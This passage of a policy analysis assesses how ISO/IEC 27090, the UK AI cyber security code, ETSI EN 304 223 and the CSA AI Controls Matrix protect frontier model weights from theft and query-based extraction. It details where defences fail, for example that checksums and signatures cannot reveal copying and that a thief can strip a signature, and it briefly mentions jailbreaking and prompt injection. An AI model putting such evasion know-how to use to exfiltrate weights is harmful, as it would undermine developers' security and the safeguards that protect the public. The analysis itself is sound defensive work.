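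With **query monitoring**, the developer checks for patterns across many requests, such as unusually heavy use, odd inputs, or a series that seems to cover the range of possible inputs systematically. The developer can then slow down or suspend the account. However, a legitimate customer testing the model on a broad set of questions may produce similar patterns. OWASP says such detections always need further analysis, and that extraction is typically hard to prevent if an attacker has access and the model allows intensive use.

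Clause 7 covers how these measures can affect each other. For example, monitoring works better if the developer keeps records of inputs and outputs. But those records contain the pairs that an imitator needs, so the developer has to protect them from theft too.

### Why the same defences miss a copied file

All three defences act on requests to a running model. Someone who copies the weight files makes no such requests, so limiting requests, monitoring them and restricting outputs do not prevent the copying. OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* lists rate limits, access control and detection among the protections that no longer apply to a stolen copy.

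| Measure | Effect on extraction by queries | Effect on theft of weight files |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Slow down the collection of answers | None |
| Less detailed outputs | Make each answer less useful for training | None |
| Query monitoring | May reveal systematic collection | None; copying a file is not a query |
| Access control for customers | Reduces the number of possible attackers | None against staff or intruders who can reach the storage |
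| Watermark hidden in the model | Sometimes helps to prove imitation afterwards | Better evidence afterwards, if the owner finds the copy |
| Encryption and access control for stored weights | None | Make the files harder to reach and use |
| Trusted execution environment | None | Isolates the running model from other software |

The watermark is the only measure in the table that applies to both attacks, but it does not prevent either of them. It is a secret marker that lets the owner check whether a suspicious model derives from theirs. If an intelligence service stole a model and kept it to itself, the owner would have no suspicious model to check.

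Defences against file theft are equally unsuited to extraction. RAND's higher security levels limit how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At four bytes per token, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each total about 4 gigabytes, or 0.4 percent of a one-terabyte model. A limit that prevents theft of the weights could still let an attacker collect all of those answers.

### What the annex on conventional attacks adds

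Annex B is the most relevant to weight theft because, going by its title, it covers conventional attacks that take a special form against AI. OWASP's page on conventional threats to running systems covers a similar subject and gives an idea of what the annex might contain. It lists direct theft of the parameters, in which an attacker breaks into the live system and takes them from storage or memory, or during transfer. It also lists side-channel attacks, which infer details of the model from its response times, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions.

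The recommended defences are access control and encryption for the stored parameters, and a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a processor that isolates its contents from the rest of the machine. OWASP suggests random delays and physical shielding against side channels, and storing the model in a deliberately confusing form to make it harder for a thief to understand.

These are sensible measures, but OWASP does not specify how strong they have to be. The page focuses on what is different about AI, so it leaves the details of conventional attacks to other resources. If Annex B takes the same approach, developers will learn that attackers can break in and steal weights, but will have to look elsewhere for how to stop a capable intruder.

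OWASP's account of the consequences is also incomplete. For theft from a running system, it lists lost intellectual property and the chance to practise attacks on the copy. It mentions the removal of safeguards only under extraction, although a thief with the actual weights can remove the developer's safety training directly. IsecT finds a similar limit in ISO/IEC 27090, which addresses attacks that concern the owner of an AI system rather than threats to users or third parties. ISO/IEC 42001 is better on this point because it at least requires an organisation to consider harm to society.

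### Does it disregard insiders?

IsecT criticises the published standard for "largely disregarding" threats from within the organisations that develop and use AI. It made the same criticism of the drafts without the "largely", and in *AI security standard 27090*, a post about the final draft, it called insider threats "underrepresented". This matters for weights because RAND considers insiders among the biggest risks to a developer at SL2.

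IsecT's evidence for this is thin. It quotes the opening of clause 5, "Attacks on AI systems can occur throughout the AI system life cycle", to show that the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks. But an employee who takes a bribe to copy the weights is also attacking deliberately, and could do so at any stage of the life cycle. IsecT lists insiders alongside design flaws, bugs and power problems, which a standard about attacks might reasonably leave out. The same reasoning arguably covers careless employees, but it doesn't cover employees who steal the weights.

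There are better reasons to suspect a gap in the standard's coverage of bribery and extortion. IsecT says the standard mostly concerns technological controls, whereas defences against these methods depend heavily on how a company selects and supervises its staff. The methods are also not specific to AI, so there is little reason to discuss them in a standard with this scope. However, clause 5 is about applying information security, which in established practice includes vetting staff and restricting their access. A developer that followed the clause would probably have some protection against insiders, even if the standard rarely mentions them.

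The drafters could have drawn on more specific measures. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* recommends screening development staff, giving them only the access they need, and storing model parameters in separate areas with restricted access. It also recommends technology that hides the parameters from engineers, even while a model is in use. This is close to RAND's SL3 rule that authorised staff cannot simply open the weights file. OWASP notes that no ISO/IEC standard covers hiding parameters in this way, though the note may be older than ISO/IEC 27090.

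No public description of the standard mentions a limit on what trusted staff can do with the weights, so IsecT is probably right about the standard's emphasis, but "largely disregarding" is one commentator's judgement. Even on a fairly generous reading, clause 5 would give a frontier developer only general advice on access, and a researcher who needs the weights for work would have legitimate access to them.

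### Answers to the five questions

ISO/IEC 27090 does better than ISO/IEC 42001 on the first question, whether the standard names weights as an asset. ISO's abstract lists AI models among the things that need protecting, and Annex A connects attacks to assets. "Model" is broader than "weights", but a developer using the standard could hardly overlook model theft altogether.

ISO/IEC 27090 discusses model theft and explains how to reduce the risk, but it only gives guidance. It does not require organisations to keep model weights confidential, and they can choose other measures or none.

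ISO/IEC 27090 classifies techniques rather than attackers. IsecT says the standard concerns "motivated and capable adversaries", which could mean anyone from a skilled criminal to an intelligence service. A student with one account and a state-backed company with thousands could both attempt the same extraction technique, but a rate limit that stops the student might barely delay the company.

Judging by its scope and list of clauses, ISO/IEC 27090 does not appear to define levels of protection. Its advice is for organisations of all sizes, and each has to decide how much of it to apply as its models become more dangerous.

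ISO/IEC 27090 contains no requirements, so an outsider cannot certify that a developer meets it. But an auditor could use it when checking a developer against another standard. If the developer's ISO/IEC 42001 risk assessment covered extraction but left out break-ins, the auditor could point to Annex B and ask why. The developer would need an answer, but it could not fail the audit merely for departing from the guidance.

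## The UK Code of Practice and the ETSI baseline standard

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27090, the UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI requires developers to protect their model weights. The requirement is in a single sentence that names model weights, which ETSI later copied into a European standard, EN 304 223. How much protection a developer must provide depends almost entirely on how the word "proportionate" in that sentence is interpreted.

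### From UK consultation to European standard

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology consulted the public from 15 May to 9 August 2024 on its plan to introduce a voluntary code for organisations that build or use AI, and then base a global standard on it. The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) reports that 80 percent of respondents endorsed the plan, and that support for the individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 percent. These figures are little evidence about the protection of weights, because few people would object to principles as broad as "Secure your infrastructure".

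The UK government's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), the web page that accompanied the Code, reports that respondents to the call for views mainly wanted help putting the principles into practice. The government responded with an implementation guide and submitted both the guide and the Code to ETSI. techUK's *Government responds to call for views* notes that the government also wanted internationally aligned requirements, which helps explain why it took a British code to a European standards body.

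| Date | Document | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | UK Code of Practice, with implementation guide | Voluntary government code |
| April 2025 | TS 104 223 | ETSI technical specification |
| May 2025 | TR 104 128 | ETSI guide with examples |
| December 2025 | EN 304 223 | European standard |
| In development, January 2026 | TS 104 216 | Conformity assessment for EN 304 223 |

A European standard has more authority than a technical specification because national standards organisations vote on it, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* points out. The approval procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025.

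The sentence on weights is the same in the UK Code, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223, 2025), and ETSI's European standard of the same title (2025), but ETSI changed some of the text around it.

In the provision on sensitive data, just before the sentence on weights, ETSI added a reference to clause 5.2.3 "for details on securing data". That clause covers the supply chain and contains no such details, so the reference is probably an editing mistake.

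ETSI also stopped making conformity depend on outside documents. The technical specification listed 21 of them as normative, including ISO/IEC 27001 and the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The European standard still lists all 21 but has no normative references. The old list was hardly workable, since many of the documents were never written as requirements. But the change also removed the only firm link between the baseline and a general security standard. The UK Code is an addendum to a separate code for software, whereas EN 304 223 only assumes that an organisation already has "broader software security practices".

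### The sentence on weights

Provision 5.2.1-4.2 applies where training data or model weights "could be confidential". In that case, "Developers shall put proportionate protections in place."

The condition covers any developer that keeps its weights closed, and probably also one that has not yet decided whether to publish them. It sensibly excludes published weights. However, it depends on whether the weights are secret, not on what a thief could do with them, so it applies equally to a closed model that sorts invoices and one that finds flaws in banking software.

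The duty applies only to developers, which ETSI defines as anyone who creates or adapts a model or system. A cloud company that runs a copy of someone else's model on its own machines is probably a "System Operator" instead. General provisions on securing assets still apply to the cloud company, but the one provision that names weights does not. The developer "should" make sure that its cloud contracts support compliance, but this is only a recommendation, so a developer can conform to the standard without following it.

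ETSI also says the standard is not designed for academics who build systems only for research and will not deploy them. This probably doesn't exempt a frontier company's unreleased models, because the company is not an academic. But it shows that the drafters were thinking mainly about deployed products.

ETSI doesn't define "proportionate" in the standard. Its guide to the technical specification, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), explains that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously for high-risk situations to once a year for lower risks, but it has no similar explanation of "proportionate".

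### Provisions that reach the weights indirectly

EN 304 223 has 72 provisions under 13 principles, and 49 of the provisions contain at least one "shall". Several provisions could help protect weights without mentioning them explicitly.

| Provision | Force | What it requires or recommends | Limit for weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1, threat modelling | Shall analyse threats; should address AI-specific attacks | Analysis and management of security risks | None of the examples is theft of the model |
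| 5.2.1-2, asset security | Shall | Processes and tools to track, authenticate and secure assets | No stated strength |
| 5.2.1-4, sensitive data | Shall | Protection against unauthorised access | Does not cover staff who have authorised access |
| 5.2.2-1, access control | Shall | A review of access controls and a choice of "appropriate measures" | The organisation decides what is appropriate |
| 5.2.2-2, API limits | Shall | Controls against attacks through the interface for customers | Affects model extraction, not copying of files |
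| 5.2.2-3, separate environments | Shall | Dedicated, separated development environments with least privilege | The stated reason is to contain training data |
| 5.2.5-2.1, independent testers | Should | Outside security testers with relevant skills | Optional |
| 5.5.1-1 and 5.5.1-2, disposal | Shall | Secure disposal on transfer; secure deletion on decommissioning | Old checkpoints of a live model may escape both |

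The provision on threat modelling gives three examples of AI-specific attacks: data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive facts about the training data from the model's answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in that data). A developer could study all three without considering its weight files. But it would still have a general duty to analyse threats, so an assessor could object if it left out weight theft altogether.

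Provision 5.2.1-4 may protect weights better than the sub-provision that names them. It requires organisations to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access and does not include the word "proportionate". Its examples are training and test data, but ETSI's guide also counts "model parameters" as sensitive data. If the provision therefore covers weights, a developer could not defend weak access controls merely by calling them proportionate. However, the drafters gave weights their own sub-provision with softer wording, which suggests that they wanted that wording to apply. Neither provision clearly covers a researcher who has legitimate access and copies the weights.

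The access control provision only explicitly requires an organisation to "evaluate" its access control frameworks and "identify" appropriate measures, not to carry those measures out. An assessor would be unlikely to accept measures that exist only on paper, especially as 5.2.1-2 separately requires tools to secure assets. But the organisation still chooses the measures.

The most useful provision in the table is probably 5.2.2-3, because it requires technical controls that enforce least privilege, meaning that people and programs get only the access they need. A developer that applied this strictly would have to check whether each person who can read the weights needs to. At a company where 300 researchers can open the file and 20 need to, the other 280 should lose access. At SL3, RAND recommends redesigning the work so that those 20 no longer need to read the file, which the provision does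 not call for.

The disposal rules require an organisation that transfers a model to someone else to dispose of it securely, and one that decommissions a model to delete "applicable data and configuration details". The applicable data presumably includes the weights. But training also produces many intermediate checkpoints, which a developer may keep for years while the finished model stays in service. The disposal rules don't apply during that time because the model has been neither transferred nor decommissioned, so an old checkpoint on a forgotten server would fall under the asset inventory that 5.2.1-1 requires.

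None of the standard's 72 provisions covers staff vetting or the physical security of buildings or machines. Physical access and human intelligence account for 12 of the 38 routes to the weights in RAND's list. The standard does require AI security training for staff, which may help against attackers who trick employees but is not much use against those who bribe or blackmail them.

### Proportionate to what?

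A protection can be proportionate to the developer's own possible loss, the harm theft would cause others, the strength of likely attackers, or what the organisation can afford. The choice among these makes a very large difference for frontier weights.

Suppose a developer estimates a 2 percent yearly chance that a foreign intelligence service steals its weights. The theft would cost the company $50 million in lost business, so its expected loss is $1 million a year. Isolated hardware that would prevent the theft costs $30 million a year, which is far out of proportion to the company's own expected loss. But if the stolen model would also cause $5 billion of damage to other people, the expected harm to them is $100 million a year, more than three times the cost of the hardware. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones well. The developer could call either buying the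 hardware or declining to buy it proportionate under provision 5.2.1-4.2.

The rest of the standard tends to judge risk by the developer's own potential loss. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires system operators to consider "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance" when choosing controls. This provision doesn't bind developers as such, but a frontier company that runs its own model is also an operator. Provision 5.1.3-4 similarly recommends that developers and system operators monitor their infrastructure "according to risk appetite". A company's risk appetite is a poor measure of how much security is needed when other people bear most of the risk.

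ETSI's guide is mostly similar. For the provision on weights, it lists the dangers as unauthorised access, theft of intellectual property and exposure of confidential information, with a higher risk of data breaches and of breaking regulations. It does not mention what a thief might do with the model. The guide excludes the misuse of AI models from its scope, though it says good security will help to reduce misuse. Its example of how a provider of large language models should rank its risks singles out only copyright violation for a high rating, because of the legal liability.

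There is some support for measuring proportionality against harm to society, although EN 304 223 does not require it. The guide recommends threat modelling that captures "potential impacts on stakeholders", and the standard's list of stakeholders includes "affected entities" who never use the system. A developer could therefore count people harmed through the use of a stolen model. ISO/IEC 42001 is clearer on this point, so a developer that follows both standards would have a good argument for including harm to society.

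The guide adjusts its advice to an organisation's resources. It excuses small organisations from some formal reviews and suggests that they use simple checklists or volunteer testers. By the same logic, a company that spends billions on computing should do much more than average.

### What the guide recommends for weights

The guide illustrates the provisions with four kinds of organisation:

- organisations such as a hospital or a local council that build a chatbot on someone else's model
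- a mid-size software company that adapts an openly available model to detect fraud
- a technology company that develops a large multimodal model and sells access to it
- small organisations that develop an open-access model or build on one

Of the four, the technology company is closest to a frontier developer. However, the guide gives no example specific to the provision on weights for any of them. It only refers to the measures for sensitive data in general.

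The first of those measures is encryption. The technology company encrypts its stored model files and sends data only over encrypted connections, which protects the weights if someone steals a disk or intercepts a transfer. Encryption does not help much if an intruder takes over the account of an employee who is allowed to decrypt the files. The weights also have to be in usable form when the model runs, so an attacker who controls the running system may be able to copy them from memory unless the hardware prevents it.

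For **access control**, the guide advises both the technology company and the fraud detection company to limit access to essential staff and approved automated processes, and to require more than a password to log in. Giving both the same advice is strange for a provision about proportionality, because the fraud detection company started from a model that anyone can obtain, while the technology company may hold one of the most valuable files in the world.

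The guide also recommends **monitoring**, with automatic alerts for unusual access to model weights. One example is an alert for very large downloads, which is a good way to detect weight theft because the files are so big. But the guide gives this example for the small organisation with an open-access model. For the technology company, it again refers to the fraud detection example, which includes alerts for access to the weights but does not mention download size.

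The strongest advice on weights appears under a different provision, 5.2.1-2 on tracking and securing assets. There, the technology company keeps its weights in "protected and isolated storage using a separate dedicated enclave". The guide takes this from *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It is the only measure for weights that the guide reserves for the technology company, so the drafters saw that a large developer needs more. They did not specify what the enclave must be isolated from, who may enter it or how much data may leave.

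Together, these measures come close to RAND's SL2. A well-designed enclave might reach parts of SL3, but none of the guide's examples stops authorised staff from reading the weights.

The guide contains no requirements, and ETSI states that organisations can meet the provisions in other ways. Some of the examples are also incomplete. For instance, the technology company applies "a rate limit of X requests per minute per user" to prevent bulk extraction of a model's answers, but the guide does not suggest a value for X.

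### Testing whether a developer conforms

The guide does not cover how to verify conformity, which is the subject of TS 104 216, "Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)". EN 304 223 describes TS 104 216 as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the provisions. TS 104 216 was still in development in January 2026, according to the public-sector news site Wired-Gov, so ETSI published the standard before it had finished the method for checking conformity.

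TS 104 216 could in principle define "proportionate". It might instruct assessors to check whether a developer had considered harm to outsiders, or to try to copy the weights. However, EN 304 223 cites it only as an informative reference, so conformity does not depend on it. A developer that did not want to take a demanding test in TS 104 216 could still claim to meet EN 304 223 without contradicting its text, though customers might not believe the claim.

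The standard requires security testing only for models and systems that a developer releases to operators or users. Unreleased models are exempt, although their weights may be the ones an attacker wants most. For released models, the standard recommends independent testers but does not require them.

The guide's suggested tests mostly cover the model's behaviour. The technology company tests for jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), bias, extraction attacks and the leaking of memorised training data. The guide also recommends that outside specialists test the security of the company's platform and customer interface. These specialists might well find a path to the weights. But such a test usually lasts a few weeks and stays within agreed limits, so passing it is weak evidence that the system would withstand an intelligence service with a year to attack it.

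### Why the drafters kept it short and universal

All 72 provisions fit on six pages. The drafters had good reasons for this brevity, most of which are unrelated to frontier developers.

The UK government argued that everyone in the AI supply chain needs clarity about which baseline requirements to implement. For example, a hospital's chatbot may depend on a software company, which depends on a model provider, which depends on a cloud company. Each can undermine the others' security, so there is much to gain if all of them do the basics. ETSI (2025) made the same case when it announced the technical specification, describing its purpose as raising the security level "of all AI systems". On the standard's web page, ETSI also argues that consistent baseline protections provide assurance across the supply chain.

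Small organisations are a large part of the intended readership. Help Net Security's *13 core principles to strengthen AI cybersecurity* (2025) reports that ETSI planned case studies for them. One of the guide's examples is a rural development organisation that runs a chatbot on pest control. Such an organisation cannot defend itself against a state and has no reason to try, so it would ignore a baseline that required it to. In *Polish presidency AI workshop*, Cadzow (2025), the chair of the ETSI committee, called security standards "a launchpad for innovation" rather than a limitation, and a standard can hardly be one if most companies cannot meet it.

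A short text also lets ETSI put the details in other documents. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026) reports that in June 2026 ETSI released TS 104 033, a specification for the computing platforms that run AI training and inference. Rules about hardware fit better in such a document than in a general baseline. According to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, a report on the risks of generative AI, TR 104 159, is also due.

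This is a strong case for having a baseline, and "proportionate" is a reasonable word for one because it lets a single sentence cover both the pest control chatbot and the frontier model. But the sentence gives equally little guidance on both. This hardly matters for the chatbot, because common sense and ordinary security practice fill the gap. There is no such common understanding of how to secure a frontier model. Even RAND's experts could not agree on what the higher levels need, so "proportionate" could mean anything from a good access policy to a sealed device.

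The UK government may also have expected other rules to cover frontier models. When it published the Code, a minister mentioned separate, "highly targeted legislation" on the most powerful AI systems in a statement on the UK Parliament website. If that legislation had set stricter rules, the Code would not have needed to include them. But the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill.

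### Legal standing

The UK Code is voluntary. The government defines "shall" as "a requirement for the voluntary Code", so its requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow the Code. Wired-Gov reported that the government would soon update the Code to align with EN 304 223. The sentence on weights is already the same in both documents, so the update should not change it.

EN 304 223 is voluntary too, although its front page can make it look mandatory. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. These duties do not require any company to follow EN 304 223.

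A European standard can gain legal force by becoming harmonised. The European Commission requests a standard to support a particular law and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company which follows the standard meets the part of the law it covers. EN 304 223 does not appear to have this status. Its foreword mentions no request from the Commission, and the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives and regulations. The standard refers to the EU's AI Act only to explain how the roles in the two texts correspond. The Act has its own cybersecurity duty for the most capable general-purpose models, and a developer therefore cannot rely on EN 304 223 as proof that it has met that duty.

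The standard could still become binding through contracts. An organisation that works with an outside provider must carry out due diligence and "should" make sure the provider follows the standard. The guide suggests that a company with a chatbot ask its model provider for evidence of compliance. If enough large customers asked for this, a frontier developer would find it hard to refuse. But those customers would mostly care about their own data and a reliable service, and few would have reason to ask how the provider guards its weights.

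### The baseline and the five questions

The UK Code and EN 304 223 name model weights in a requirement, so a developer cannot claim to have overlooked them. Both ISO/IEC documents are less explicit about weights as an asset.

The two texts also require confidentiality, at least in general terms. A developer with no protection for its closed weights would clearly fail. One that let every employee copy them to a laptop would probably fail too, because that also conflicts with least privilege. For developers with stronger protections than these, it is hard to say what would count as a failure.

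Neither text names an attacker. ETSI comes closest in provision 5.1.2-2, which requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". This is much stronger language than "proportionate protections", but ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, so the provision does not cover theft of the model. The standard's introduction lists similar threats, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, which ETSI (2026) repeated when it announced the standard.

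There are also no levels, so the same 72 provisions apply to every organisation in scope and do not become stricter as a model becomes more capable. The guide's recommended measures vary by what an organisation does with AI and how large it is, not by how dangerous its models would be if someone else obtained them.

An outside assessor can check much of the baseline, such as whether the developer keeps an asset inventory, separates development from production, and has tested its released models. The assessor could also confirm that the weights are protected and ask the developer why those protections are proportionate. But if the developer answered that they match its corporate risk tolerance, nothing in the standard would clearly rule that answer out.

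## The Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix

EN 304 223 deals with model weights in one sentence. The AI Controls Matrix is far more detailed, with 247 control objectives and separate guidance for companies that train their own models. That guidance mentions weights repeatedly, but mostly in the parts on encryption and data centres. The Model Security part is mainly about altered or manipulated models and does little to prevent copying.

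### How the matrix works

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) had 243 control objectives, and version 1.1 (June 2026) has 247, in 18 domains such as encryption, data centre security and human resources. The matrix extends the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls for cloud services. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, names Model Security as the only entirely new domain.

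The matrix builds on a cloud catalogue, which is an advantage for protecting weights. Most of the 38 routes in RAND's list are not specific to AI, and general cloud security covers many of them. For example, the matrix has controls on physical security and staff screening, which EN 304 223 leaves out.

The Alliance divides responsibility among five roles.

| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
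| Cloud service provider | Runs the underlying infrastructure | A company that rents out AI chips |
| Model provider | Trains and distributes models | A frontier developer |
| Orchestrated service provider | Runs a platform that connects and manages models | A service that gives businesses access to several models |
| Application provider | Builds products on top of models | A software company with a customer service chatbot |
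| AI customer | Uses the result | A bank that buys the chatbot |

One company can have several roles. For example, a frontier developer that sells its own chatbot is both a model provider and an application provider. The matrix has a separate set of guidelines for cloud companies that store another company's weights, whereas the sentence on weights in EN 304 223 applies only to developers.

The Alliance also classifies each control objective by type, who is responsible for it, the part of the system it concerns, life cycle stage and threat category. The threat category helps a developer find the controls for a given kind of threat, but it doesn't indicate how capable the attacker is.

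The control specifications are short instructions, such as "Design and implement physical security perimeters", and other documents give the details. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommend ways for a developer to carry out each control, and its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) list what an auditor should check. A company can also use a questionnaire to assess itself or a supplier. The questionnaire has 320 questions, an average of 1.3 per control, which is too few to cover any control in much depth.

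Organisations choose which controls apply to their role and systems. Most of the specific advice on protecting weights is in the implementation guidelines. These are only recommendations, so a developer can meet a control without following them.

### The 13 Model Security controls

Bregkou includes "Model weights protection" in a list of what the Model Security domain addresses. The table shows what the 13 controls require.

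| Control | What it requires | Effect on theft of weight files |
|---|---|---|
| MDS-01, training pipeline | Secure the pipeline that trains the model | Indirect: makes it harder to plant code that sends weights out |
| MDS-02, artifact scanning | Scan model files for vulnerabilities and attacks at each stage and handover | Indirect: may catch a file that attacks the machine loading it |
| MDS-03 to MDS-05, documentation | Document each model, set minimum contents and check them against the current model | None |
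| MDS-06, attack analysis | Assess the adversarial threats to each model | Little; the guidance concentrates on attacks such as poisoning and extraction |
| MDS-07, hardening | Make the model more resistant to those attacks | None |
| MDS-08, integrity checks | Compare checksums of model checkpoints | None |
| MDS-09, signing | Sign models and verify the signatures | None |
| MDS-10, monitoring | Watch for sudden changes in the model's performance | None |
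| MDS-11, failure | Prepare for failures of the model and the systems that run it | None |
| MDS-12, open models | Assess the risks of using open models | None |
| MDS-13, file formats | Store models in secure formats | Indirect: stops some files from running code when loaded |

None of the 13 specifications uses the word "weights". They refer to "model artifacts" and "model checkpoints", which include weights, but the aim is to find malicious or altered files.

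MDS-01 comes closest to protecting weights from theft. The guidelines recommend multi-factor authentication and least privilege for the repository that contains the pipeline's code. An intruder who could edit this code might add an instruction to send every new checkpoint to an outside server, so restricting access to the repository blocks one way to steal weights. But a researcher without access to the repository might still be able to read the checkpoints. The guidelines also recommend dividing the pipeline into segments with their own security measures, and a developer could choose to include strict limits on checkpoint access among them.

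MDS-02 and MDS-13 protect against model files that contain hidden code. Some model formats allow a file to run code when someone opens it, so an attacker could break into a developer's network through a model that a researcher downloads. The guidelines recommend using a format such as SafeTensor, which avoids this problem. These controls may therefore prevent a break-in that would end in theft, but they have no effect on an intruder who gets in another way.

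The documentation controls are much more detailed than these. For MDS-04, the guidelines list 12 headings that a model's documentation should cover, including example inputs, ethical considerations and the history of changes. This documentation helps customers, but no heading covers where the developer keeps copies of the weights.

Bregkou's claim is reasonable if "protection" means protection against tampering. A developer that thought it also meant confidentiality could carry out all 13 controls and still leave its weights readable by everyone at the company.

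### Why an integrity check misses a theft

MDS-08 relies on a cryptographic hash function *H*, which turns a file of any size into a short value, often 256 bits long. If *W* is the weights file, the developer calculates

*h* = *H*(*W*)

and stores *h* somewhere safe. To check the file later, the developer calculates the hash again and compares it with *h*. If someone has changed even one weight, the two values will almost certainly differ.

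If an intruder copies the file to another machine, the copy, *W′*, is identical to the original, so *H*(*W′*) = *H*(*W*) = *h*. The original is unchanged, so it passes the next check. MDS-08 requires a check at least once a year, depending on risk, or whenever the model changes hands. More frequent checks would reveal tampering sooner, but they would not reveal that the file had been copied.

MDS-09 adds a digital signature, which links the file to the developer. The developer uses a private key to calculate

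*s* = Sign(private key, *h*)

and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the developer signed this exact file. A data centre that verifies signatures before loading a model will reject one that an attacker has altered. However, a thief can copy *s* together with *W*, and the signature will be just as valid on the thief's machine. The thief can also run the weights with software that doesn't check signatures.

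The signature might help the thief sell the weights, because a buyer could use it to confirm that they are genuine. The implementation guidelines recommend public registries that link signing keys to their owners, which would make this check easier.

MDS-09 is titled "Model Signing/Ownership Verification", and a signature could help a developer prove where a stolen file came from. But the thief can delete the signature and change one weight very slightly, so that the file's hash no longer matches the developer's records. The model would still work as before.

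| Event | Checksum | Signature | Log of file access | Alert on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a weight | Fails | Fails | Shows that someone changed the file | No effect |
| An intruder copies the file over the network | Passes | Passes | Shows that someone read it, unless the intruder avoids the log | May go off |
| A researcher copies the file to a disk and leaves with it | Passes | Passes | Shows what may look like normal work | No effect |

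The auditing guidelines for these two controls include some confidentiality checks, but none on who can read the weights in the checkpoints. Under MDS-08, auditors check who has access to the checksum repository. Under MDS-09, they check the restrictions on access to the private signing keys.

To encrypt the weights *W*, the developer stores *C* = *E*(*k*, *W*), where *E* is an encryption method and *k* is a secret key. An intruder who copies *C* without *k* has a useless file. The developer then has to protect a key of perhaps 256 bits instead of a file of several terabytes, but must still protect the weights while they are decrypted.

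### Encryption and keys

The encryption domain has 21 controls. The most important for weights is CEK-03, which requires "data protection at-rest, in-transit and, where applicable, in-use" with certified cryptographic libraries. The specification doesn't mention weights, so it applies to them only if they count as data. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance on incident response treats them as data, listing model parameters among "AI-specific data types".

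For CEK-03, the guidelines recommend encrypting exported weights before distribution or deployment. This wording leaves out checkpoints that never leave the research cluster. Other recommendations partly fill the gap:

- CEK-02: make specific people responsible for encrypting weights, and control access to checkpoint storage by role.
- CEK-10: use only certified libraries to generate the keys that protect weights and checkpoints.
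- CEK-12: change those keys regularly, and sooner if someone accesses a model in an unusual way.
- CEK-15: have several people approve the activation of a key when deploying a model.
- CEK-18: restrict archived keys to governance and compliance staff.

A developer that applied all of these would be fairly well protected against someone who stole a disk or broke into a storage server.

Changing keys does not protect encrypted weights that an intruder has already copied. Suppose an intruder copies the encrypted weights in March, and the developer re-encrypts the originals with a new key in April. If the intruder obtains the old key in June, they can still decrypt the March copy. The developer therefore needs to destroy old keys as well as replace them. CEK-14 requires this once a key is "no longer needed", but a developer that wants to be able to restore old models may need their keys for years.

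Encrypting stored files does not protect the weights in the memory of a running model, and the phrase "where applicable" lets the developer decide that protection during use does not apply. The guidelines for DSP-22, a privacy control, describe training models inside trusted execution environments to protect private training data. The same hardware could help keep the weights secret.

CEK-07 comes closest in this domain to graded protection. The guidelines recommend a matrix that matches encryption to each model's sensitivity, with "proprietary, regulated, public" as example levels. However, a company's invoice-sorting model and its most capable frontier model could both be proprietary. A developer could add a higher class for the frontier model, but the control doesn't require one.

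The general advice on encryption is also less useful than its length suggests. The guidelines for all 21 controls repeat nearly the same six steps, such as writing a policy, getting it approved and reviewing it every year.

### Buildings, machines and staff

The data centre domain contains some of the most concrete advice on weights. For DCS-08, which requires physical security perimeters, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends an "isolated secure room for storing model weights and sensitive training datasets". It also recommends tamper-evident seals on server racks and escorts for visitors. For DCS-10, it recommends requiring staff to pass both a badge check and a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, as they approach the training systems. A developer that uses someone else's data centre should check that its physical security is equivalent.

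These measures address several of the seven routes in RAND's list that involve unauthorised physical access. However, unlike RAND's SL3, the guidelines don't specify what the room must be isolated from. A hacker could still reach weights in a locked room through an ordinary network connection.

DCS-03 may be the most useful specification for weights in the domain. It requires written or cryptographically verifiable authorisation before anyone moves hardware, software or data to another site. For models, the guidelines add encryption, separate management of the keys, and approval from both technical and security staff. A researcher who took the weights home without permission would break this rule, even if their job allowed them to read the file. The rule would not physically stop the researcher, and an intruder would ignore it, but an auditor could check whether every known off-site copy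 has an approval.

In the human resources domain, HRS-01 requires a policy on background checks for all new employees, including contractors, in proportion to the classification of the data they will access and the "acceptable risk". The guidelines recommend completing the checks before giving anyone access to critical AI systems. Their examples are model endpoints, training data and administrator consoles, and a developer could reasonably add weight storage.

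Screening at hiring might expose a candidate with a false identity, but it can't predict whether a trusted employee will take a bribe two years later. RAND's SL4 therefore includes a continuing reliability programme for people with direct access to the weights.

### More copies, more targets

Some of the advice in the matrix makes weights harder to protect. CCC-09 requires a process for undoing changes that cause errors or security problems. The guidelines recommend saving the previous state of a system, including its model weights, with every approved change. A developer that approved one change a week would have 52 saved states after a year, many of which might include a full set of weights. Each set would need the same protection as the live model, because a thief would only have to steal one of them.

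Extra copies help a developer recover from a failure or an attack on the model's integrity, but they also give a thief more places to look. The guidelines do not discuss this conflict.

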